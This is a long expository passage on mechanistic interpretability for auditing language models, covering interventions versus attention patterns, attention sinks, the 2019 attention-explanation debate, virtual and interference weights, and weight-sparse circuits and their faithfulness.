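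The most direct way to test a fitted model is to use it to predict the effects of interventions that were not used to fit it. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* applies this test to networks fitted to recordings from mice. Standard recurrent networks matched the recorded activity but predicted the effects of light stimulation poorly. Some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons with structured connections, improved the predictions.

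### What transfers to a network with known weights

In the fly, training a model on a task supplied the synapse strengths needed for direction tuning. Researchers can use recordings to choose between models that perform almost equally well on the task, and could use stimulation to correct the results of both methods. An auditor of a language model already has the exact weights, which is a large advantage in a densely linked network. Lappalainen and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies that had the same links and signs but unknown strengths. When the networks had 10% of all possible links, the responses of matching neurons in the originals and copies had a correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the links, the correlation was only 0.38. Even rough estimates of the strengths raised it above 0.9 at every density.

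Instrumental variables are also mostly unnecessary. They correct for hidden inputs, which a language model does not have, and an auditor with full access can calculate derivatives exactly instead of estimating them from many noisy samples. But the conditions for a valid instrument matter in experiments that edit the prompt. If an auditor changes a word and both component X and the model's answer change, X may not have caused the new answer. The word is not a valid instrument for X, because it can also affect the answer through many other components. Overwriting X directly avoids this problem.

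Using a prior looks more promising. An auditor could combine estimates that take little computation, such as those from attribution patching, with a limited number of measured effects. The effect of a component with an estimate near zero would then remain somewhat uncertain, whereas a fixed short list would exclude that component for good. The auditor would still have to measure some of these low-ranked components, because only data can correct a wrong prior. The saving may also be smaller than in the fly simulation, because a transformer's weights rule out far fewer direct effects than the connectome, which correctly ruled out nearly all of them.

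The ambiguity about gains also arises when an auditor explains a language model with a simplified circuit of a few components. The auditor has to choose or fit the strengths in this circuit, and two versions can give the same outputs but different results when B changes. Intervening on B in the language model itself shows which version is right. Knowing the original weights exactly settles this only if the auditor works out how the simplified parts correspond to the original ones.

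## Attention patterns tested by intervention

Researchers have often treated easy-to-read plots of attention patterns as explanations, assuming that the words with the most attention led to the model's answer. They began testing this assumption in 2019 on small text classifiers and have since tested it on language models with billions of parameters.

### From attention to contribution

A head computes its pattern by comparing vectors. The query matrix turns the vector at position i into a query q_i, and the key matrix turns the vector at each position j into a key k_j. The share of attention that i gives to j is

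A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the number of dimensions in a query or key and m runs over all positions up to i. This function is called the softmax. The head then adds up the terms A_ij v_j, where the value vector v_j (written W_O W_V x_j earlier) is what it copies from position j.

The length of each term in this sum is the attention share multiplied by the length of the value vector. A position with a share of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.05 adds a vector of length 0.04. A position with a share of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. The second adds a vector five times as long, although its attention share is an eighth as large.

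The direction of the value vectors matters too, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure a position's contribution by three factors:

contribution = A_ij · (length of v_j / length of o_i) · cos(v_j, o_i)

Here o_i is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, and the cosine is 1 if v_j points the same way as o_i and −1 if it points the opposite way. The contributions in a layer sum to one, but some can be negative. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention alone accounted for 5.5% of the variance in contributions. Without the first token of each text, it accounted for 45%, and attention multiplied by the cosine accounted for 83%.

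Cunningham and Cirone also tested these measures by intervention in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Predictions worsened most when they ranked tokens by contribution, and raw attention was the least reliable measure. Multiplying attention by the length of the value vector improved the ranking, but also accounting for direction improved it more.

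### Attention sinks

The first token distorts these figures because it often gets a large share of the attention, whatever the text is about. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines such attention sinks as tokens that get a lot of attention but contribute little. They arise because a head's attention shares must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the surplus goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero.

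A sink can still affect the model. Predictions became steadily worse as Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B. The sink's value vector points slightly against those of the other tokens, as *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) also reports. Cunningham and Cirone suggest this vector cancels the many small contributions that would otherwise add up to noise.

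The measured effect of a sink also depends on how the experimenter removes it. In the example above, setting the first position's value vector to zero removes only its term, which has length 0.04. Another method sets the sink's share of attention to zero and rescales the other shares to sum to one. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this method to test steps in a model's written reasoning. In the example, the sink's share of 0.8 kept the other terms small, so removing it this way multiplies them by five, and the second position's term grows from 0.2 to 1.

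Some tokens that look like sinks in an attention pattern contribute heavily to the head's output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines models that process both images and text. In most of the models with sinks, image-token sinks received 29 to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the length of the head's output. In the layers of Gemma 4 that attend only to nearby tokens, however, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size and supplied most of the output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats only sinks with large value vectors as influential.

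### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and compute a vector, called a state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a share of the attention and averages the states, using these shares as weights. The prediction depends on this average. In one example, a network judged a film review negative and gave a lot of attention to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the states but moved the attention to other words, mainly "was". The output stayed at 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 means positive. They found such alternative patterns for many texts, and even shuffling the shares at random often changed the output very little.

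They also deleted words one at a time and compared the effect of each deletion with the word's share of attention. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset. Agreement between attention and gradients was similarly low, at 0.08 to 0.47, but rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 in simpler networks where each state depended on only one word. This suggests that agreement is weak because a recurrent network's state at one word also contains information about the words around it, so attention to a position is not the same as attention to the word there. The same is true of a transformer after its first layer, because heads have already moved information between positions.

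Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith reported similar results in the same year. They found only a weak relation between attention and gradient-based measures of importance, and removing the words with the most attention often had little effect, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026).

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative patterns. The network learned to compute its attention pattern along with everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace bypassed that computation and chose a new pattern separately for each text. Film reviews in one dataset average 179 words, and the prediction is a single number, so some other weighting of the 179 states will almost always give the same result. The existence of alternatives therefore does not show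 that the learned pattern has no effect on the prediction.

In their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter first forced all the shares to be equal. On two sets of news articles this barely changed accuracy, so the networks hardly needed attention and its pattern could explain little. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next they trained complete networks to reproduce the original predictions with patterns as different as possible from the originals. The networks succeeded, but their patterns differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did. Finally, they gave each pattern to a simpler network that processes every word in isolation and has to use the pattern it is given. The table shows the F1 scores.

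| Pattern given to the simpler network | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Learned by the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The learned patterns beat equal shares on all four datasets, while the alternatives did worse than equal shares on both sets of film reviews. The learned patterns therefore pick out words useful for the task, but this does not show that the original network relied on them.

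Later work found that alternative attention patterns are harder to produce in other settings. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports this for networks that also learn to predict missing words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training produced alternatives for classification but not for answering questions or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

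The dispute is mainly about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which give people a sensible reason for a prediction, from faithful ones, which describe how the model actually reached it. A plausible explanation can be useful even if others would work equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the alternative patterns are a reason for caution when an explanation is meant to be faithful.

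Attention patterns can replace experiments only if they explain the network's predictions faithfully. The weak correlations with word deletion, which neither side disputes, are stronger evidence against this than the alternative patterns are. If two states hold the same information, like the two routes in the backup network described earlier, moving attention from one to the other would leave the prediction unchanged even though the network had used the first.

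### Changing attention inside language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention in four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information across a sentence. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer. The largest constant, 2, multiplies a token's exponentiated score by 7.4 before normalization.

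At a distance of five tokens, the average share on such a token rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). These are relative increases, so only a small part of the total attention moved at each of these positions. The models' use of context did not improve overall:

| Model | Effect of more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation |
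|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no significant effect |
| LLaMA-1B | no significant effect |
| LLaMA-3B | up to 5.0 points worse, from two runs |
| OPT-1.3B | up to 2.8 points better at short distances and 1.5 points worse at longer ones, about zero overall |

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that more attention to these tokens helps a model use its context, but weaker evidence that attention to them has no effect. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They also applied the same change to every head, so gains in some heads could have offset losses in others.

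Dangal and Shakya also compare two models, but the comparison does not support their conclusion. Attention falls more steeply with distance in LLaMA-1B than in OPT-1.3B. When the models had to pick out a name from 80 tokens earlier, LLaMA-1B ranked it above three distractors in 58.5% of trials and OPT-1.3B in 84%. The model with the steeper fall did worse, as one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya describe this as the opposite of what the attention curves predict. Their better evidence is that both models did better at longer distances, where attention was lower, but this is hard to interpret because the longer distances also put more text between the target and a distractor.

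Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, ran a related test on a new type of model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model uses a softmax, instead of the usual additive residual stream, to set how much each layer draws on the results of earlier ones. These shares are spread over layers instead of words, but one might interpret them the same way. Javadov removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining shares, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell on 200 simple retrieval questions.

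| Source | Share in attention layers | Effect of removal | Share in MLP layers | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token vectors | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks of layers | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Most recent finished block | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

In the MLP layers, the original token vectors had less than half the current block's share but five times its effect. The most recent finished block had about a tenth of the total share in both kinds of layer and almost no effect. Part of the mismatch may arise because the shares are averaged over all layers at the last token, while nearly all the effect of the original token vectors came from the first third of the layers.

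### Attention compared with measured effects

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compares attention with activation patching in a two-layer transformer that classifies elliptic curves. These are equations such as y² = x³ − x, and the model predicts whether a curve has finitely many rational solutions (rank 0) or infinitely many (rank 1). Its input is a list of 128 numbers calculated from the curve, and it is right about 99% of the time. An extra position collects information from the list for the final answer.

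Konda ran the model on a rank-1 curve, replaced the activation at one position with its value from a rank-0 curve, and measured how far the output moved towards the rank-0 answer. An effect of 1 means the output moved all the way. The table gives averages over 200 pairs of curves, along with the share of attention from the extra position to each number in one head of the first layer.

| Position in the list | Patching effect | Share of attention |
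|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect of any position, although it received almost no attention. The position with the most attention in the table, position 11, had little effect. The table covers only one head, so another head may have attended to position 31. The effects are also small, which means the model's decision depends on many positions.

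An analyst could have learned from the attention patterns that prime positions matter, but not which ones matter most. Across 50 trained copies of the model, 198 of the 200 heads in the first layer gave more attention to prime positions than to composite ones. This makes mathematical sense because the numbers at prime positions determine all the others. Seven of the ten positions with the largest patching effects were also prime, although primes make up only 31 of the 128 positions.

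In a third study, the text that received the most attention had no measurable effect on behaviour. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave 50 tasks to Qwen3.5-4B, each requiring a tool that always failed. After at least five failed attempts, they inserted one of five messages and recorded whether the model eventually gave up. They also measured how much attention the model's next tokens gave to the message, in the 36 tasks where they had this measurement for all five.

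| Message | Words | Share of attention | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.30 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.43 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.47 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, with words scrambled | 36 | 0.55 | 8% |

The scrambled message drew more than half of the attention, but the model gave up no more often than it did with no message. Santana and Vico conclude that attention increases with how surprising the words are. Length could also explain the four intelligible messages' shares of attention, since longer messages have more tokens to attend to and the shares rise in exact order of length. But length cannot explain the difference between the scrambled message and the original, because they contain the same words.

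This experiment shows that attention did not predict which message would change the model's behaviour. Because it intervened on the text and not on the attention, it does not show what would happen if the attention changed and the message stayed the same. The sample was also small, and the attention figures come from only one of the model's 32 layers.

### What patterns can predict

Attention patterns still contain useful information about a model's behaviour. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) examines three StarCoder2 models, which complete computer code. The researchers treated each head's pattern as an image, trained a vision model to summarise it, and grouped similar summaries. Using only these groups, a classifier predicted whether the code model's next token was correct with 55 to 70% accuracy on most tasks,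 compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then tested whether the heads that were most informative for the classifier also mattered to the code model. They set the outputs of these heads to zero and ran the model on 1,000 predictions it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. In the best case, removing a small number of heads produced a net gain of 271 correct predictions, or 13.6% of the 2,000. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use if the model makes fewer mistakes there, because there would be fewer errors to correct and more correct predictions that could become wrong.

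Removing hundreds of the most informative heads made every correct prediction wrong. When the same number of random or uninformative heads were removed, accuracy fell more gradually. Attention patterns therefore helped find heads that matter to the predictions, although zeroing so many heads at once can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

The patterns were less useful for predicting the effect of removing a head. Accuracy rose whether the researchers removed a few of the heads most associated with correct predictions or a few of those most associated with errors. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing a few heads settles the competition, but they have not tested this.

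Attention patterns sometimes match the results of patching. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes models with one attention layer with concentrated patterns and another with diffuse ones. Patching both layers restored no more of the effect than patching the concentrated layer alone.

Attention can also help interpret the result of an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) first measures each head's effect by patching, then divides the credit among tokens by multiplying that effect by each token's share of the head's attention and the length of its value vector. The attention weights only suggest where the head's information came from. The score ignores the direction of the value vectors, so it can give credit to tokens whose contributions cancel.

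### Why a head attends where it does

Some methods for tracing a model's computation, such as attribution graphs, hold the attention patterns fixed and so do not explain them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method called ACC++ that looks for their causes. Before the softmax, the score that links a position d to an earlier position s is

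score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. Each vector is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the score divides exactly into a part for each component. ACC++ also splits Ω into separate channels by singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple ones. What one component writes into one channel is a candidate signal.

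A signal increases a position's share of attention only if it raises that position's score relative to the others. If two positions score 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention, and a signal that adds 3 to both scores leaves this share unchanged. ACC++ therefore ranks signals by their effect on the share after the softmax. It removes them in that order, recalculating the share each time, until the share falls below a threshold. It then repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that sent the signals. The trace needs only one forward pass because ACC++ removes the signals in the formula, without rerunning the model.

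Franco and colleagues applied the method to sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The average trace in Gemma-2 2B had 87 components and 215 links, compared with 688 and 7,086 in an earlier version of the method. They also had a language model write a short description of each signal. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of the descriptions fit texts with a strong signal better than they fit random texts, but in Gemma-2 2B only 31% did.

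The traces revealed differences that the attention patterns do not show. For example, one head in GPT-2 Small attends to the correct name whether that name comes first or second in the sentence. When it comes second, the head responds to a signal from four earlier heads that marks the name as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

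ACC++ explains a head's attention but does not measure how much that attention affected the answer. Each removal changes the input to one head and holds everything else fixed, so the method measures only a signal's direct effect on a share of attention. In a separate test, Franco and colleagues removed some signals from the running model, which often changed its performance on the name task. The method also cannot trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal, and the researchers still choose the threshold by a rule of thumb.

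### What a pattern licenses

A high attention weight shows which position a head could have drawn information from, but not how much that information mattered. The information may not come from the word at that position, since earlier heads may have copied it there from elsewhere.

A very small attention share allows a firmer conclusion if the analyst also knows the length of the value vector, which comes from the same run. A position with a share of 0.001 and a value vector of length 2 can add a vector of length 0.002 at most. If the head's output has a length of 1, that position supplied almost none of it. This limit applies only to that head. Another head may have attended to the same position, and a later layer may amplify a small contribution, so ruling out an effect on the answer still requires an intervention.

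## Reading circuits from weights

Unlike attention patterns, a model's weights do not change with the text, so a circuit read from them would hold even for inputs that nobody has tested. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, compare this hope to reading a computer program. Auditors would benefit greatly, because no set of test prompts covers everything a model may encounter in use.

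### How to calculate a virtual weight

Suppose component i adds its activity a_i, multiplied by a vector w_i, to the residual stream. A later component j gets its input by taking the dot product of the stream with a vector r_j. The part of j's input that comes straight from i is

r_j · (a_i w_i) = (r_j · w_i) a_i

The number r_j · w_i is the virtual weight from i to j. For all pairs at once, the virtual weights form the matrix

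V = W_in W_out

where the rows of W_in are the vectors r_j and the columns of W_out are the vectors w_i. Most models also rescale the stream before each component, which multiplies these links by a factor that varies with the text.

The simplest case is the direct path from the current token to the logits. The matrix W_E turns the token into a vector, and the matrix W_U turns vectors into logits. Their product W_U W_E is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues showed that in a transformer with no layers, this table can at best approximate how often one token follows another. In larger models, it often seems to encode pairs that grammar does not explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

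MLP neurons are harder to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often replace an MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to reproduce the MLP's output with only a few active units at a time. These units, called features, tend to have clearer meanings. *Circuit Insights* (2025) introduces WeightLens, a method that describes features from a transcoder's weights without a dataset. For features that do not depend on context, its descriptions were at least as good as those of existing methods.

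However, a transcoder's weights may not reflect the mechanism of the model it imitates. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network with a known mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers, replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links without changing the behaviour.

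### Why unwanted links appear

Suppose three features must pass through a stream with only two dimensions. Each of three later units should copy one feature and ignore the other two, so the ideal virtual weights are 1 for matching pairs and 0 for the rest. But a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, and the most even arrangement of three spaces them 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each feature has a virtual weight of −0.5 to both units that should ignore it.

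These extra weights often do no harm. If the later units use a ReLU, an input of −0.5 gives an output of zero, so the extra weights don't affect the output while only one feature is active. When two features are active at strength 1, each matching unit receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. This error adds little to the training loss if the two features rarely occur together.

Real models have far more features and neurons than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Two random directions in a stream of 256 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.06, where 1 means identical directions. Among 4,096 such products, the largest would be about 0.22, so some unwanted links will be strong by chance.

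Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these unwanted links, or interference weights, in small networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained two networks from different random starting points, the weights the task required were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the required weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

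Interference weights are part of the model, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. An auditor who filters out these weights could therefore miss behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less for alignment than the useful ones, but are not fully convinced.

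### A model small enough to check

In 2026, Turner and colleagues became the first to identify a specific interference weight in a trained transformer and measure the harm it did. Their model has one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters, and they trained it on English text and code. It does not rescale its residual stream, so its virtual weights are exact products of matrices.

They replaced the model's 1,024 MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. The inputs are 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 possible positions.

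| Link | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21 million |
| Feature to logit | 17 million |
| Input to logit, through an attention head | 84 million |
| Input to feature, through an attention head | 84 million |
| Pair of inputs to attention score | 105 million |

The total is 331 million, over a hundred times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues scored these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities:

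effectiveness = ½ · average over texts of aᵀFa, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here p lists the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, and a lists what the weight adds to each logit. F is the Fisher information matrix, which converts small changes in the logits into a measure of how far the probabilities move. For a weight w that leads straight to the logit of token j, the formula becomes

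effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where s is the activity of the weight's source. Take two weights whose sources both have an activity of 1. One has a size of 3 and leads to a token with a probability of one in a million. The other has a size of 1 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.2. The smaller weight is about 18,000 times as effective, because raising the logit of a nearly impossible token barely changes the output.

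Effectiveness does not indicate whether the predictions get better or worse. Helpfulness does, because it is the average change in the model's loss when the experimenter ablates the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. For a weight that leads straight to a logit, the change in loss on one token is

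ln(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if token j comes next, otherwise 0)

If a positive weight raises the logit of a token that does not come next, removing the weight lowers the loss and so improves the prediction.

Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of every virtual weight on about 537 million tokens of text. Most weights help on some tokens and do harm on others, so it is hard to tell whether their average effect is positive or negative. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight would have taken too much computation, even in this tiny model, so for the model as a whole they measured it on random samples, using a billion tokens.

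### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". None of the three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. An analyst who read only the weights would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to continue "IN" with "utions". The weight makes predictions worse whenever it affects them, but it seldom does, because other paths lower the logit for "utions". It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

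Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The top continuations are then all in capitals. The link from "IN" to "utions" is strong evidence of interference because it connects two tokens without involving a transcoder, so a badly chosen feature cannot explain it.

### Size compared with effect

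The largest weights sometimes do have the most causal influence. One feature in the model responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". These large weights are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the order. An analyst who looked only at this feature, and not at "IN", would have good reason to trust the size of the weights.

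A feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, falls between these cases. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down, but harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

Another feature becomes active on line breaks in code. Attention to earlier code activates it, and strong negative weights from spaces and other blank characters keep it inactive on those characters. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which makes it look more sensitive to position than it is. Position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions almost cancel, like the two routes in the network where B = 0.9A. The negative weights from blank characters are among the most effective weights into the feature, so ranking by effectiveness helped Turner and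 colleagues find this explanation.

In a sample of 1,111 weights from across the model, those with little effectiveness had almost no effect on the loss. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each of the six kinds of link, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Size separated helpful from harmful weights less consistently, and both occurred across the whole range of sizes.

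### How many weights remain

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them might leave a circuit simple enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss | Fall in the typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.01 | 1% |
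| 85% | 0.07 | 7% |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level. But even with 85% of the weights gone, about 50 million remain, 17 times the original model's parameter count. Removing 99% brings the total close to that count and seriously damages the predictions.

A better score is unlikely to solve the problem. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average, though many of those averages were too small to distinguish from zero. Preserving 90% of the total helpful effect would still require keeping the most helpful 2.4% of all weights, or about 8 million, and preserving 99% would require about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of individual weights, and removing many weights together could do more or less damage than the sum of their individual effects.

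In this sample, the total effect of the harmful weights on the loss was about a thirteenth as large as that of the helpful weights. Interference therefore seems to be a much bigger problem for someone trying to read the weights than for the model's predictions.

Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens are the wrong units for describing the model. Describing the same model in other terms can take far fewer weights. If it treats all French words alike, for example, one link from "French" could replace thousands of links from individual words. Some of their transcoder's features also responded to unrelated things, and they stopped training the model while its loss was still falling. Both may have made the weights look more complex than necessary.

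Neither score can be computed from the weights alone. Effectiveness requires the source's activity and the model's output probabilities on hundreds of millions of tokens, and helpfulness is measured by ablation. This ablation differs from ordinary ones because the 331 million virtual weights are products of only 2.9 million parameters, so no change to the original parameters would remove the link from "IN" to "utions" without changing other links.

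### Correcting weights for shared activity

Anthropic's researchers had earlier found interference in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many of the virtual weights between its features went unused over millions of tokens, because the features they connected were never active together. Measuring the helpfulness of each link is not feasible at that scale, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible links.

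The researchers instead multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. For a source i and a target j, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = V · average of (a_i when a_j is above zero, otherwise 0)

and the target-weighted version (TWERA) is

TWERA = V · (average of a_i a_j) / (average of a_j)

TWERA gives more weight to texts on which the target is strongly active, since weak activity is often harder to interpret. Both scores are zero for two features that are never active together, however large V is. In an 18-layer research model, ranking by TWERA brought many interpretable links to the top for a feature that promotes the names of games. Some of the highest-scoring links had tiny virtual weights, so the ranking depended more on activity than on wiring.

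Inhibition causes a more serious error. Suppose a virtual weight of −2 silences its target whenever the source is active. The two features are then never active together, so ERA and TWERA are zero despite the weight's consistent effect. Effectiveness avoids this error by calculating how active the target would have been without the weight. Otherwise, Turner and colleagues found the scores similar, and they expect more progress from better units than from a better score.

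### Training models with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent tangled wiring from forming. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

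For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest circuit, a set of units that could do the task while every other unit stayed fixed at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss. Ablating only the units in the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

One circuit determines whether a string is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP produces two signals, one that indicates an opening quotation mark of either kind and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main components have 41 links to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that an analyst could understand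 this circuit without any examples of the task.

They are less hopeful about more complex circuits. The circuit that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 links, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. Even with 99.9% of the weights at zero, tracing this circuit would probably require data from the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports more success with single weights, a large fraction of which could be explained individually in sparse models but not in dense ones. But the same weight can contribute to several circuits in different ways, so explaining weights one at a time is not enough to explain a behaviour.

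The bracket circuit did lead to a successful prediction. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence for the circuit than its small size, because it shows how the unpruned model behaves on new inputs.

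Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple English sentences and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then tested whether the pruned circuits matched what the complete model does.

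In one test, the circuit had to follow a meaningless rule, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about 10 units. So a small, accurate circuit can exist for a task the model never learned.

Other circuits did real tasks, but differently from the complete model. In the complete model, one attention head attended to the name in the sentence. In the pruned circuit, it spread its attention evenly and relied on units that were active only at names. Another unit was positive for men's names in the complete model but negative for women's names in the circuit.

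The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged him", in which the pronoun matches the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it cannot have relied on this shortcut. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit with a low enough loss. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender.

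Drori blames the search, not sparse training. The search removes nearly all of the network and keeps whatever combination of units gives the right answer. Gao and colleagues replaced the removed units with their averages. Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have been more faithful. The results show that small size and high accuracy are not enough to establish that a circuit is right, but they do not show that the circuits of Gao and colleagues are wrong.

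### Components learned by ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, keep the dense model and look for better units inside its weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

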